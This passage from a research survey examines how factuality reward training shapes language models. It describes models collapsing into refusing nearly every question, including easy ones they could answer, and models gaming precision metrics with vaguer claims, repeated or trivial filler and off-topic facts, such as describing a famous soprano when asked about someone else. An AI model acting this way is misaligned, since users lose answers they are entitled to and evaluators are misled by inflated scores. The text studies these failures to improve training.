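The full KnowRL reward has two more terms: +1 or −1 for the format, and the share of claims in the model's reasoning that the evidence supports. Amatya and colleagues describe the second term as applying only to wrong answers, in which case it changes the threshold. If the evidence supports half of the claims in the reasoning behind a wrong answer, the penalty for that answer is only 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.6.

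Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a refusal, which puts the threshold for answering at a 1/2 chance of being correct. They also trained models with a reward of −0.5 or +0.5 for refusing. The table shows their results on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, for a Llama model with access to retrieved documents.

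| Reward for refusing | Refusing pays below | Refused (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4 | 26.9 | 57.7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7 | 15.8 | 50.5 |

Raising the refusal reward from −0.5 to 0 added 8.6 points of refusals, with wrong answers falling by 7.5 points and correct ones by 1.1. The next increase added 9.7 points of refusals, but correct answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6. This matches what the thresholds predict, since a reward that makes refusing score better than answering at a 60% chance of success should remove more correct answers than wrong ones.

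Penalizing refusals makes models guess again. When Ren and colleagues changed the refusal reward from +1 to −1, the threshold dropped to zero, so even a guess with no chance of being right scored at least as well as a refusal. Refusals rose at first, probably because wrong answers were also penalized, then fell sharply as the model learned to guess. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult short factual questions, the model's final rate of wrong answers was 79%, compared with 58% under the original reward.

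*TIAR* (2026) proposes a refusal reward that varies with the question's difficulty. It is +1 when all the model's attempts fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. Refusing still breaks even at a 50% chance of success, as in TruthRL, but the incentive is larger for questions that are clearly too hard for the model or clearly within its ability.

### A higher score with fewer correct answers

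KnowRL's SimpleQA score is the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly, so refusals do not count. Amatya and colleagues compared the checkpoint that Ren and colleagues released with the original model on the same 500 questions. The score rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, close to the improvement they quote from the original work. But refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, so the number of attempted questions fell from 449 to 35, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

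The higher score is only weak evidence that the checkpoint was even good at choosing which questions to answer. A random selection of 35 of the original model's 449 attempts would include two or more correct answers about 15% of the time.

Still, most of its refusals were reasonable. The original model was wrong on 98% of the questions it attempted, so refusing nearly everything cut wrong answers from 440 to 33, with only seven fewer correct answers. Many people would prefer a model that does this. But the rise in accuracy on attempted questions, from 2.00% to 5.71%, looks like a gain in knowledge that the counts don't support.

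Ren and colleagues also report results on 300 SimpleQA questions, where the change was milder. Refusals rose from 20% to 41%, and the score rose from 2.09% to 2.81%. These rates correspond to five correct answers both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from attempting fewer questions. But they point out that the tuned models kept or improved their scores on difficult science and mathematics questions, averaged over five runs, so the models had not simply learned to refuse everything.

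Training directly on FActScore can have a similar effect. For comparison, Ren and colleagues tuned a second model on its own high-scoring outputs, following the method of Tian and colleagues. Refusals on the 300 questions rose from 21% to 56%, and correct answers fell from seven to one. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, the same tuning slightly increased wrong answers, so the effect depends on the questions.

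### How training collapses into refusal

Amatya and colleagues also trained KnowRL models themselves, and four of their five runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of the training questions. Across those four runs, the average response shrank from 344 tokens to 89. Two of them used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the published one. The other two used the published settings but skipped the supervised stage that comes before reinforcement learning. Repairing a fault in the factuality term did not prevent this.

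The fifth run combined the supervised stage with the published settings, and refusals stayed near 0.2%. Its average reward settled at about −0.64. Under the published formula, refusing every question would earn at least 0, even with the wrong format. The run therefore avoided collapse because training did not reach this higher-reward strategy.

GRPO can speed up the shift toward refusals. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, and the model attempts a hard question eight times, producing seven wrong answers and one refusal. The refusal scores above the group's average and receives an advantage of about 2.6, while each wrong answer receives about −0.4. *KARL* (2026) finds that groups like this, with wrong answers and refusals but no correct ones, dominate early training and push the model into an "abstention trap". Once every answer in a group is a refusal, the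 rewards are all equal, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

The refusals also spread to questions the model can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. A refusal earned no reward, and an error carried a penalty. On 500 new questions of the easier kind, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it still got 94% to 97% right.

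Penalties on hard questions trained the model to refuse questions in general. In a control run, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed into refusing within ten steps. It stayed that way for about 6,000 steps before it began answering most easy questions again, though this was a single run.

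#### Why the KL penalty does not prevent it

The KL penalty should keep a model that normally answers from refusing everything, but it is weakest where the model needs it most. Write the probability of answering as P = σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts and v₀ is its value in the starting model. If m is the average gain from answering, the gradient that changes v is

$$P(1-P)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

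The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the KL penalty. The factor P(1 − P) multiplies both and approaches zero as the model stops answering. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, the pull back toward the original model is 0.42β when P has fallen to 0.12. It is only 0.009β when P has fallen to 0.001, although the model is then much further from where it started.

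Refusing everything also carries only a small penalty. For this model, it produces a KL divergence of about 2.1, which subtracts 0.02 reward points at β = 0.01. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero as the model makes fewer errors, so the training curve looks like progress. Che and colleagues show that the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's answers, would prevent a complete collapse because its penalty grows without limit.

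Dividing advantages by the standard deviation adds another distortion. When refusals are so common that a group contains at most one answer, a lone answer's advantage has the same size whether it is right or wrong, however large the penalty for errors. Che and colleagues calculate that training then encourages any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of 4.5, for example, the reward should discourage answers with less than an 82% chance.

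#### When collapse is avoidable

Che and colleagues' analysis assumes that a model would lose points on average by answering every question, and they built their training mixture to meet this condition. They suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training data probably did not meet the condition, for instance because the documents retrieved for each question make correct answers more common. TruthRL's penalty of 1 also puts the intended threshold at 1/2, where GRPO's distortion leaves it unchanged.

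*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied a related choice between a sure reward b and an attempt that earns r with probability p and otherwise nothing. In one setting, the model received the sure reward for answering "I don't know" to grade-school mathematics problems. With p measured before training, none of the runs with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Some runs slightly below 1 also survived, because the model's attempts improved before the sure option replaced them. Adding 1 to every KnowRL reward gives b = 2 and r = 3, so the threshold of pr/b = 1 falls at the same success rate of 2/3.

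Another option is to remove refusals from training. Che and colleagues trained models to answer every question and report a confidence c. The reward combined a term for correctness with 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Users can then discard answers below whatever confidence they choose. In three runs with the smaller model, the share of questions answered above the chosen confidence rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The correctness term needs enough weight, because otherwise a model could get a higher reward by answering hard questions wrong and reporting low confidence. In these runs, the researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results do not show that a model can learn to state it in words.

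### Telling honest restraint from gaming

Shorter answers and refusals are a legitimate way to raise a factuality score when they mainly remove claims that would have been wrong, but they are gaming when the score rises mainly because the metric ignores missing information. Comparing the model's outputs before and after training is enough to tell which happened.

For long answers, the simplest test is whether the tuned model still makes as many correct claims. If it makes fewer unsupported claims on the same prompts and about as many supported ones, it has become more selective. If both counts fall, the relevant measure is the number of true claims lost for each false one avoided. In the ten-claim example, the first cut loses 0.7 true claims per false claim removed, and the second loses 2.3. Both cuts raise precision by a similar amount, so precision alone cannot distinguish them.

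For short questions, the test is whether the model refuses the questions it would have gotten wrong. Che and colleagues measure this directly by forcing answers. Without forced answers, a useful baseline is a model that refuses at random. It loses correct and wrong answers in proportion, so its accuracy on attempted questions stays the same. A model that recognizes what it does not know should raise that accuracy by refusing.

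Wei and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. R-Tuning, one of the methods they compared with TruthRL, samples 256 answers to each training question and teaches the model to say "I don't know" if none is correct. The table gives averages over four benchmarks for a Llama model without retrieval.

| | Refused (%) | Wrong (%) | Correct (%) | Correct among attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
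| Original model | 14.8 | 53.1 | 32.1 | 38 |
| R-Tuning | 46.6 | 33.5 | 19.9 | 37 |
| TruthRL | 48.5 | 20.5 | 31.0 | 60 |

R-Tuning and TruthRL both made the model refuse nearly half of all questions. On average, R-Tuning did no better than refusing at random. It lost more than a third of the correct answers, while TruthRL lost almost none. On the hardest questions in one benchmark, which almost no method could answer correctly, the TruthRL model refused 84.5% of the time and answered the rest incorrectly.

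R-Tuning also caused refusals on an unrelated task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the original model answered 83% of the problems correctly, but the R-Tuning model refused 91% of them. The TruthRL model refused 3% and answered 85% correctly. A test set containing only questions that are very difficult for the model would not reveal this kind of damage, because almost every refusal on it looks justified.

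KnowRL does less well on this test in one of Ren and colleagues' comparisons. On the Chinese benchmark, averaged over five runs, one of their models went from refusing 35% of questions to 68%. Its correct answers fell from 7.1% to 3.3%, slightly below the 3.5% expected if it had chosen the additional refusals at random.

The result also depends on which questions count as known. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts outputs into six groups, according to whether the model knows the answer and whether it answers correctly, answers incorrectly or refuses. Refusing a known question indicates too much caution, but *FAITH* counts a question as known if even one of six sampled answers matches the reference. If the model is right only one time in six, refusing is reasonable at every threshold above zero discussed here, except where the reward for refusing is so low that guessing always scores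 better. *FAITH* would still count that refusal as a mistake. Reporting the model's success rate on the refused questions avoids this problem.

### Three-word biographies

Some very short answers come from the training data instead of the reward. FAITH first fine-tunes a model on short reference answers to trivia and science questions, then applies PPO with a reward for correctness and for how well the model appears to know the answer. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model this way and asked it for biographies, the average length fell from 274 words to 3.

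Amatya and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the supervised data, because the biographies had already shrunk to three words after the supervised stage and PPO did not change their length. The reward could also have contributed, because FAITH's matching rule accepts any answer that appears inside the reference answer. If the reference is a full date, the year alone would count as correct.

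These answers still scored higher on precision. FAITH had the highest biography precision in their comparison, at 37% against 35% for the original model. But its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 for the original model, and its F1@20 was about 0.04, compared with 0.37.

The scoring of answers with no claims matters just as much. On a set of general factual instructions, FAITH's precision was 10% when Amatya and colleagues scored such answers as zero and 78% when they excluded those answers, compared with 62% for the original model.

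### Length-matched preference pairs

One way to discourage omission is to match the lengths of the two answers in each preference pair, as Xilun Chen and colleagues did. If two answers contain the same number of claims, the one with higher precision must also contain more supported claims. Training on such a pair therefore doesn't reward the model for dropping claims.

Matching matters because preference tuning can exaggerate differences in length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that models trained with DPO on general human preferences wrote answers that were, on average, significantly longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers in their training data. A weaker KL constraint made the answers even longer. With factuality data, the risk is that answers become shorter instead.

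It is less clear how strong that opposite effect would be. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO is most sensitive to pairs of answers that differ greatly in length, which supports matching their lengths. Its analysis also suggests that DPO pushes the model toward long answers when the preferred answer is longer, but that when the preferred answer is shorter, DPO discourages the longer one without necessarily making the shorter one more likely.

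Xilun Chen and colleagues found about 3,700 pairs that met their limits on length and precision. Training on these pairs after the supervised stage raised average precision from 55.9% to 67.8%. The average detail level recovered from 17.5 to 25.7, slightly above the original model's 23.5, though it stayed below the original on two of the six benchmarks. The researchers give no scores for training without matching, so it is unknown how much matching contributed to the recovery.

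Matching controls the number of words, but two answers of equal length can contain different numbers of claims. It also offers little guidance on when to refuse, because a brief refusal is rarely within 10% of the length of a full answer. Matching did not keep the answers useful either. A GPT-4o judge preferred the tuned model's answers to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons, down from 51.0% after the supervised stage, even though the answers were now more precise and more detailed.

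## Vague, generic and off-topic claims

A count of supported claims falls when a model leaves things out, but not when the model writes just as many claims by being vaguer, repeating itself or changing the subject. Each accepted claim adds one to the count, however little the reader learns from it.

### Why vaguer claims are safer

Anyone born on July 24, 1897 was also born in 1897, and in the nineteenth century. When a claim A implies a claim B in this way, B is true whenever A is, and it may also be true when A is false:

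$$P(B) = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) \;\ge\; P(A)$$

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses this date, the aviator Amelia Earhart's birthday, as an example. They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the set of people it could describe. The table applies that idea to a model that is unsure of the date, assuming for simplicity that birthdays are spread evenly over a thousand years.

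| Claim | Chance of being true | People who fit | Information (bits) | Credit if supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born on July 24, 1897 | 0.50 | 1 in 365,000 | 18.5 | 1 claim |
| Born in 1897 | 0.80 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 claim |
| Born in the nineteenth century | 0.99 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1 claim |

Each bit of information in a claim halves the number of people who fit it. A claim that gives only the century contains less than a fifth as much information as one that gives the full date, but it can get the same credit and is almost twice as likely to get it.

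Replacing the date with the century leaves T unchanged and adds 0.49 to the expected value of S, so precision and the detail level both rise on average. F1@K rewards this change even though it penalizes omission. Making a claim vaguer helps whenever the specific version might be wrong and the vague one right. Dropping a claim, by contrast, raises precision only if the claim is less certain than the rest of the answer.

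Vagueness can still be the honest choice when a model is uncertain. Most readers would prefer the right year to a wrong date. Goren and colleagues replaced uncertain claims with vaguer ones, and across five models this gave a better balance between errors and retained information than deleting the claims. But a metric that counts claims favors the vaguer version even when the model has fairly high confidence in the specific one.

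That changes if specific claims earn more. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a supported specific claim, 0.6 for a supported vaguer version, 0 for leaving the claim out and −1 for anything unsupported. If the specific claim is true with probability p and the vaguer one with probability q, they earn 2p − 1 and 1.6q − 1 on average, so the vaguer claim is better only when p is below 0.8q. If a model is 80% sure of Earhart's birth year, it should give the exact date when it is more than 64% sure of that. Precision would favor giving only the year until the model was 80% sure of the date.

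Huang and colleagues tested this scoring on GPT-5.4's answers to the 2,280 prompts in LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers. A program estimated how well the evidence supported each claim and a vaguer version of it, then kept the claim, replaced it with the vaguer version or deleted it. One variant used fixed thresholds for these decisions, and another used thresholds tuned on separate prompts. "Specific content" in the table is the average credit per original claim before penalties for errors. The counts of supported claims were calculated from the other published figures.

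| | Claims kept | Supported claims | Precision (%) | Specific content | Score with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 11,705 | 10,804 | 92.3 | 0.923 | 0.846 |
| Deletion only | 10,823 | 10,690 | 98.8 | 0.913 | 0.902 |
| Fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 10,876 | 99.3 | 0.858 | 0.852 |
| Tuned thresholds | 11,085 | 10,935 | 98.7 | 0.926 | 0.913 |

The fixed thresholds gave the highest precision and more supported claims than the original answers, but the answers' specific content fell from 0.923 to 0.858. Judging by the figures, the fixed thresholds made about 2,100 claims vaguer, compared with only about 260 for the tuned thresholds.

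These were edits to finished answers, so they show what a claim counter misses but not what training would do. The weight of 0.6 is also crude, since replacing a full birth date with the year gets the same credit as replacing it with the century.

### Repeated and trivial claims

A model can also raise its precision without correcting any errors. If six of an answer's ten claims are supported, adding 30 true but pointless ones raises precision from 60% to 90% and leaves the four errors in place. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical language model, calls this "redundancy-induced dilution" and treats it as a known risk, but gives no figures on how often it happens.

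The reward in *Baichuan-M3* groups claims with nearly the same meaning and counts each group once, which removes the benefit of repeating a claim in different words. It also weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. This weighting does little to discourage irrelevant claims, because a claim about the wrong subject can still closely match the sentence it came from.

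Repetition appeared in an early attempt to train on factuality. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model to explain its answers to questions. In one experiment, the reward came from a larger model that judged whether the explanation was factually correct. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. When Ramnath and colleagues added a reward for varied wording, the model began to leave its explanations unfinished. They give examples of both problems but do not report how often either occurred, and the larger model did not count separate claims.

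#### How Core filters claims

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that can be added to FActScore, SAFE or a similar metric, between the steps that extract claims and search for evidence. A language model trained to recognize when one statement implies another checks the extracted claims against each other. The filter then selects the set with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. It also limits how many of the selected claims may be extraction errors that do not follow from the original sentence.

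The weight of a claim c measures how surprising it is:

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\; -\log P(c \mid h)$$

H is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject the prompt could name, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes" for a biography. A claim that follows from one of these statements has a weight near zero. A small deduction makes that weight negative, so Core drops the claim.

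Suppose a model writes all three claims about Earhart's birth but gets the day wrong. An ordinary claim counter would score this 2 out of 3. With the assumptions in the first table, the weights are about 12.8 for the date, 6.9 for the year and 2.3 for the century. The date implies the other two and has the highest weight, so Core keeps only the date and the model scores 0 out of 1.

Core doesn't help if the model mentions only the century. That claim isn't trivial, and the response contains no more specific version of it, so Core keeps it and counts it as one claim. Core uses the weights only to select claims, not to set how much credit each one earns. An off-topic claim can also be surprising and unique, so Jiang and colleagues suggest optionally multiplying each claim's weight by a relevance judgment.

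To test the filter, they fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B to write biographies full of trivial facts or repetition. The table gives precision in percent.

| | Ordinary biographies | Trivial | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| FActScore with Core | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 |
| SAFE | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| SAFE with Core | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 |

SAFE's own relevance check did not prevent the inflation, presumably because a trivial fact about a person is still about that person. Even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored 82.2% on FActScore when it wrote trivial biographies, but only 0.7% with Core.

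In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues changed about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies to false ones, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

Core may also remove useful claims. On medical questions, it lowered the SAFE score of ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and without human labels it is unclear how much of that drop came from removing useful claims. The filter depends on the accuracy of the models used to detect implication.

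These models learned to write badly by imitating bad examples, so the experiment shows that the metrics reward trivial and repeated claims, but not that training on the metrics alone would lead a model to make them. A model that Tong Chen and colleagues trained on VeriScore also produced trivial statements, which is some evidence that it can.

### Rewarding relevance

Xilun Chen and colleagues saw a different kind of padding in their early experiments with online training. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law instead, so the answer was precise and detailed but almost entirely off-topic.

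They responded with a reward that has three terms:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\, W$$

The first term is close to factual precision and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Xilun Chen and colleagues call the third term relevance, although the judge compares the two answers on overall quality. An answer without the required markers around its reasoning and final text gets −1 instead.

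The original model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also served as the judge during training. Another Llama model wrote 7,000 factual questions, imitating real user requests and LongFact prompts. The supervised stage used about 3,000 of these, and reinforcement learning used about 4,000. Reinforcement learning went through its questions once, sampling four answers to each.

The researchers then tested the models on six benchmarks: LongFact, FAVA (questions that need information from several sources), AlpacaFact (factual requests from users), the FActScore biographies, and the hard portions of FactBench and Factory, two collections of difficult prompts. VeriScore measured factuality, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's. All figures in the table are averages over these benchmarks.

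| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
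| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The model trained on precision and detail had the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but the lowest win rate when GPT-4o judged the answers. Xilun Chen and colleagues examined its answers and found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term to precision in training lowered precision by 1.6 points and supported claims by one per answer, but raised the win rate by 10.9 points.

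The effect of the detail term is harder to explain. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only 0.0024 to the reward, the same as raising precision by about a quarter of a percentage point. Such large gains in both precision and detail are surprising for so small an incentive. Each setting has a single result with no error bars, so chance may account for part of the difference. The case for the relevance term is stronger, because winning the comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, the same as raising precision by about ten percentage points.

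Even so, a model can gain more by padding its answer than by beating the original model's answer. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 30 gets 0.645 from the first term. Adding 13 supported filler claims would raise this to 0.750, a slightly larger gain than the 0.1 for a win. A detail bonus further increases the gain from padding, which fits the drop in win rate to 45.7% in the last row.

#### Comparison with preference tuning

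Online training also led to a higher win rate than preference tuning. The DPO model from the previous section had almost the same precision as the online model trained on precision and relevance, and made about three fewer supported claims per answer. But its win rate was 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for the online model and 51.0% after the supervised stage alone.

Most of that 17-point gap probably comes from the reward. Xilun Chen and colleagues chose the DPO pairs for precision, not relevance, so the closer comparison is online training on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. That is about 6 points above DPO, and the other 11 points appeared when they added the relevance term.

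The online model's win rate averaged 54.4% but varied widely between benchmarks. It won 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but only 50% to 53% on AlpacaFact, FAVA and FactBench, and 47.1% on Factory. In GPT-4o's judgment, the relevance term kept the answers about as good as before on most benchmarks, and the answers clearly improved on two.

A published pair of answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York shows that a model can become both more accurate and more generic. The original model gave an exact founding date in 1738, named a founder and said that the emergency department had over 170,000 visits a year. Xilun Chen and colleagues marked these details as wrong. The tuned model gave only the year, 1736, left out the founder and the visit count, and called the emergency department one of the busiest in the city. It also included the hospital's address, which the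 original had not. But it gave the founding year and the address twice each and added generic claims that the hospital had adapted to the city's needs and offered a wide range of specialties.

The win rate doesn't measure how much of a model's answer is filler, since GPT-4o may also have marked answers down for vagueness, repetition or poor organization. Measuring filler requires a relevance label for each supported claim.

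### Whether training adds filler

Amatya and colleagues labelled claims from five factuality-tuning methods, including their own run of the method by Xilun Chen and colleagues. They used VeriScore to judge which claims were supported and a language model to judge which were relevant to the prompt. They counted supported but irrelevant claims as filler.

Some biographies consisted almost entirely of generic or off-topic claims. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the tuned model said it might not have any information about him and went on to describe what garden designers do. The first term of the reward was 0.93 for this answer, a score that requires at least 13 supported claims. Asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model gave facts about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. For a businessman named Alexandre Hohagen, it explained the origins of his first name and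 surname and scored 0.75.

The relevance term cannot correct scores this high. A biography with a typical precision of 34% scores about 0.43 even if it beats the original model's answer. Online training compares answers to the same prompt, and for an unfamiliar name the likely alternatives are an invented biography with few supported claims or a plain refusal, which contains no claims and scores at most 0.1. The reward therefore encourages the model to follow an admission of ignorance with facts about something else.

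Across all the biographies, Amatya and colleagues found that the average reward rose with the number of filler claims. They conclude that the model can hack the reward by writing true but off-topic claims, which they found in 36% of its biographies.

The same data give little reason to think that training caused this. Methods that still wrote long answers included filler in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, and 36% is the lowest of these rates. The comparison with the untrained model is also mixed. In the table, filtered precision gives no credit for irrelevant claims, and filler is the average number of supported claims before filtering minus the average number after. Alpaca-Fact is a set of factual requests much like AlpacaFact.

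| | Precision (%) | Filtered precision (%) | Filler claims per answer | Filler among supported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, untrained model | 35.1 | 28.3 | 1.4 | 12 |
| Biographies, tuned model | 34.2 | 30.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Alpaca-Fact, untrained model | 61.8 | 49.1 | 4.0 | 20 |
| Alpaca-Fact, tuned model | 62.4 | 47.1 | 4.4 | 25 |

On biographies, the relevance filter lowered the untrained model's precision by 6.8 points and the tuned model's by 4.1. If training had taught the model to pad its biographies, the tuned model should have lost more. On Alpaca-Fact it did lose more, 15.3 points compared with 12.7 for the untrained model. After filtering, the two models' precision did not differ significantly on either set.

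Its filtered F1@K on biographies was significantly higher, at 0.342 against 0.325 with K = 20. That gain is also fragile, because it lost significance when Amatya and colleagues raised K to 23, the median after adding this model to the pool.

Errors in the relevance labels could explain differences of this size. When the two annotators of the 300-claim sample agreed, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones, so the true amount of filler is lower than the table shows, perhaps by almost half. The sample had only 50 claims from each model, too few to show whether the labeling errors affected the tuned and untrained models equally.

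A relevance filter also misses other padding. One biography in the study described its subject as a community leader in two nearly identical claims and as an activist in a third. VeriScore counted all three as supported, and the relevance labels kept them. Core would be better at removing the duplicate, but removing the facts about garden designers requires a relevance check.

#### Why the relevance term made no difference in this run

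Amatya and colleagues trained the model twice, first omitting the relevance term by mistake and then including it. The two versions differed by less than two points on every measure for long answers, and both averaged about one filler claim per biography. They found no measurable benefit from the term, which seems to contradict the 10.9-point rise in win rate that Xilun Chen and colleagues reported.

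The two results are compatible because the newer runs trained the model far less. They lasted 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In the first run, the average reward rose by only 0.014, although it varied by up to 0.9 between batches. Biography precision was 35.3% after the supervised stage and 34.2% after reinforcement learning with the full reward. Since the full reward barely changed the model's behavior, a single term in it could hardly have done so. A low rate of filler after 400 steps therefore does not rule out an increase later in training.

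The reward formula and the high-scoring off-topic answers establish that filler earns credit, but not that training increases it. The original experiment trained for long enough to test this, and its falling win rates suggest that answers got worse when the reward ignored relevance. But Xilun Chen and colleagues did not count filler claims before and after training. Showing an increase would require relevance labels, preferably from people, on answers to the same prompts from the original model, the model after its supervised stage and the fully trained one.

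## Training on the automatic checker's mistakes

Filler claims raise a score even when the checker judges every claim correctly. The checker's mistakes can raise it too, and each stage of the pipeline makes different mistakes. As with the faulty arithmetic verifiers, the dangerous mistakes are those that a model can trigger on many prompts with a single writing habit.

### Extraction

An extraction model can pick out text that makes no claim. In an example from Amatya and colleagues, one of their tuned models wrote a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, and VeriScore extracted three song titles from it as separate claims. It marked all three as supported, although a title on its own is neither true nor false. VeriScore also counted near-duplicate claims separately, as in the biography that called its subject a community leader twice. Both annotators of the 300-claim sample judged that 24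 of its entries were not claims.

A model could learn from such errors to write lists, which would raise its precision and detail level as filler claims do. This is only a prediction, because Amatya and colleagues found titles and near-duplicates in tuned models' answers but did not count them before and after training.

Their closest measurement comes from retraining a model with FactAlign, which uses SAFE's verdicts to label whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. The answers became shorter and less repetitive, and the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. The denser writing looks like a model learning to pack in more claims for the extractor to find, but it did not raise the score.

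Claim extraction is also unstable. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, the two runs produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. In a separate test, they evaluated one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts, and its F1@100 differed by 1.5 points between runs. For comparison, FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by only 2.7 points.

#### Noise and generosity

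A model can't exploit random variation, but the variation can keep it from learning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured this on a different task. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role, and the researchers could calculate exactly which ones determined the decision. This let them train the model on a reward with a known fault and still give every explanation a true score, which combined precision and recall over the features it cited. Where the table shows two figures, they come from two training runs.

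| Reward used in training | True score afterwards | Features cited, start → end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.731 | – |
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
| Measures recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
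| Checks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |

With 15% of features misread, the model ended up worse than before training, although studies of noisy verdicts on whole answers mostly found little harm at similar error rates. One likely reason is that, at 15%, an explanation has an 80% chance of containing at least one misread feature. A long answer with dozens of claims is also likely to contain at least one misjudged claim, but wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims partly cancel out when its precision is calculated.

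The two generous rewards taught the model to pad its explanations, unlike the noisy ones, because neither penalized irrelevant features. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. An extractor that turns titles and duplicates into supported claims is similarly generous, since the model loses no points for extra entries.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and a second model. The reward that checked only whether the features were enough led to padding every time, but the true score was 0.02 to 0.10 lower than with exact rewards, compared with 0.22 lower in the original experiment. None of the several explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

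### Evidence

The checker counts true claims without evidence as unsupported. Ignoring false claims that pass, a claim's chance of earning credit is therefore the chance that it is true times the chance that the search can confirm it if it is true. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an obscure fact and 70% sure of a famous one, and the search confirms 60% of true obscure claims and 95% of true famous ones. The obscure claim earns credit 54% of the time and the famous one 67%, so the model gets more reward on average for the claim that is more likely to be false.

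A model trained this way might learn to prefer well-documented facts, or even well-documented people. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, one of Amatya and colleagues' tuned models said it could not find much information and suggested that the user might mean Kiri Te Kanawa, a famous soprano. It then described the soprano's life and scored 0.67 on the factuality term of its reward.

Tian and colleagues used only people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages. This makes missing evidence less common, but the training data then exclude the most obscure subjects, for which evidence is hardest to find.

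#### Web search compared with Wikipedia

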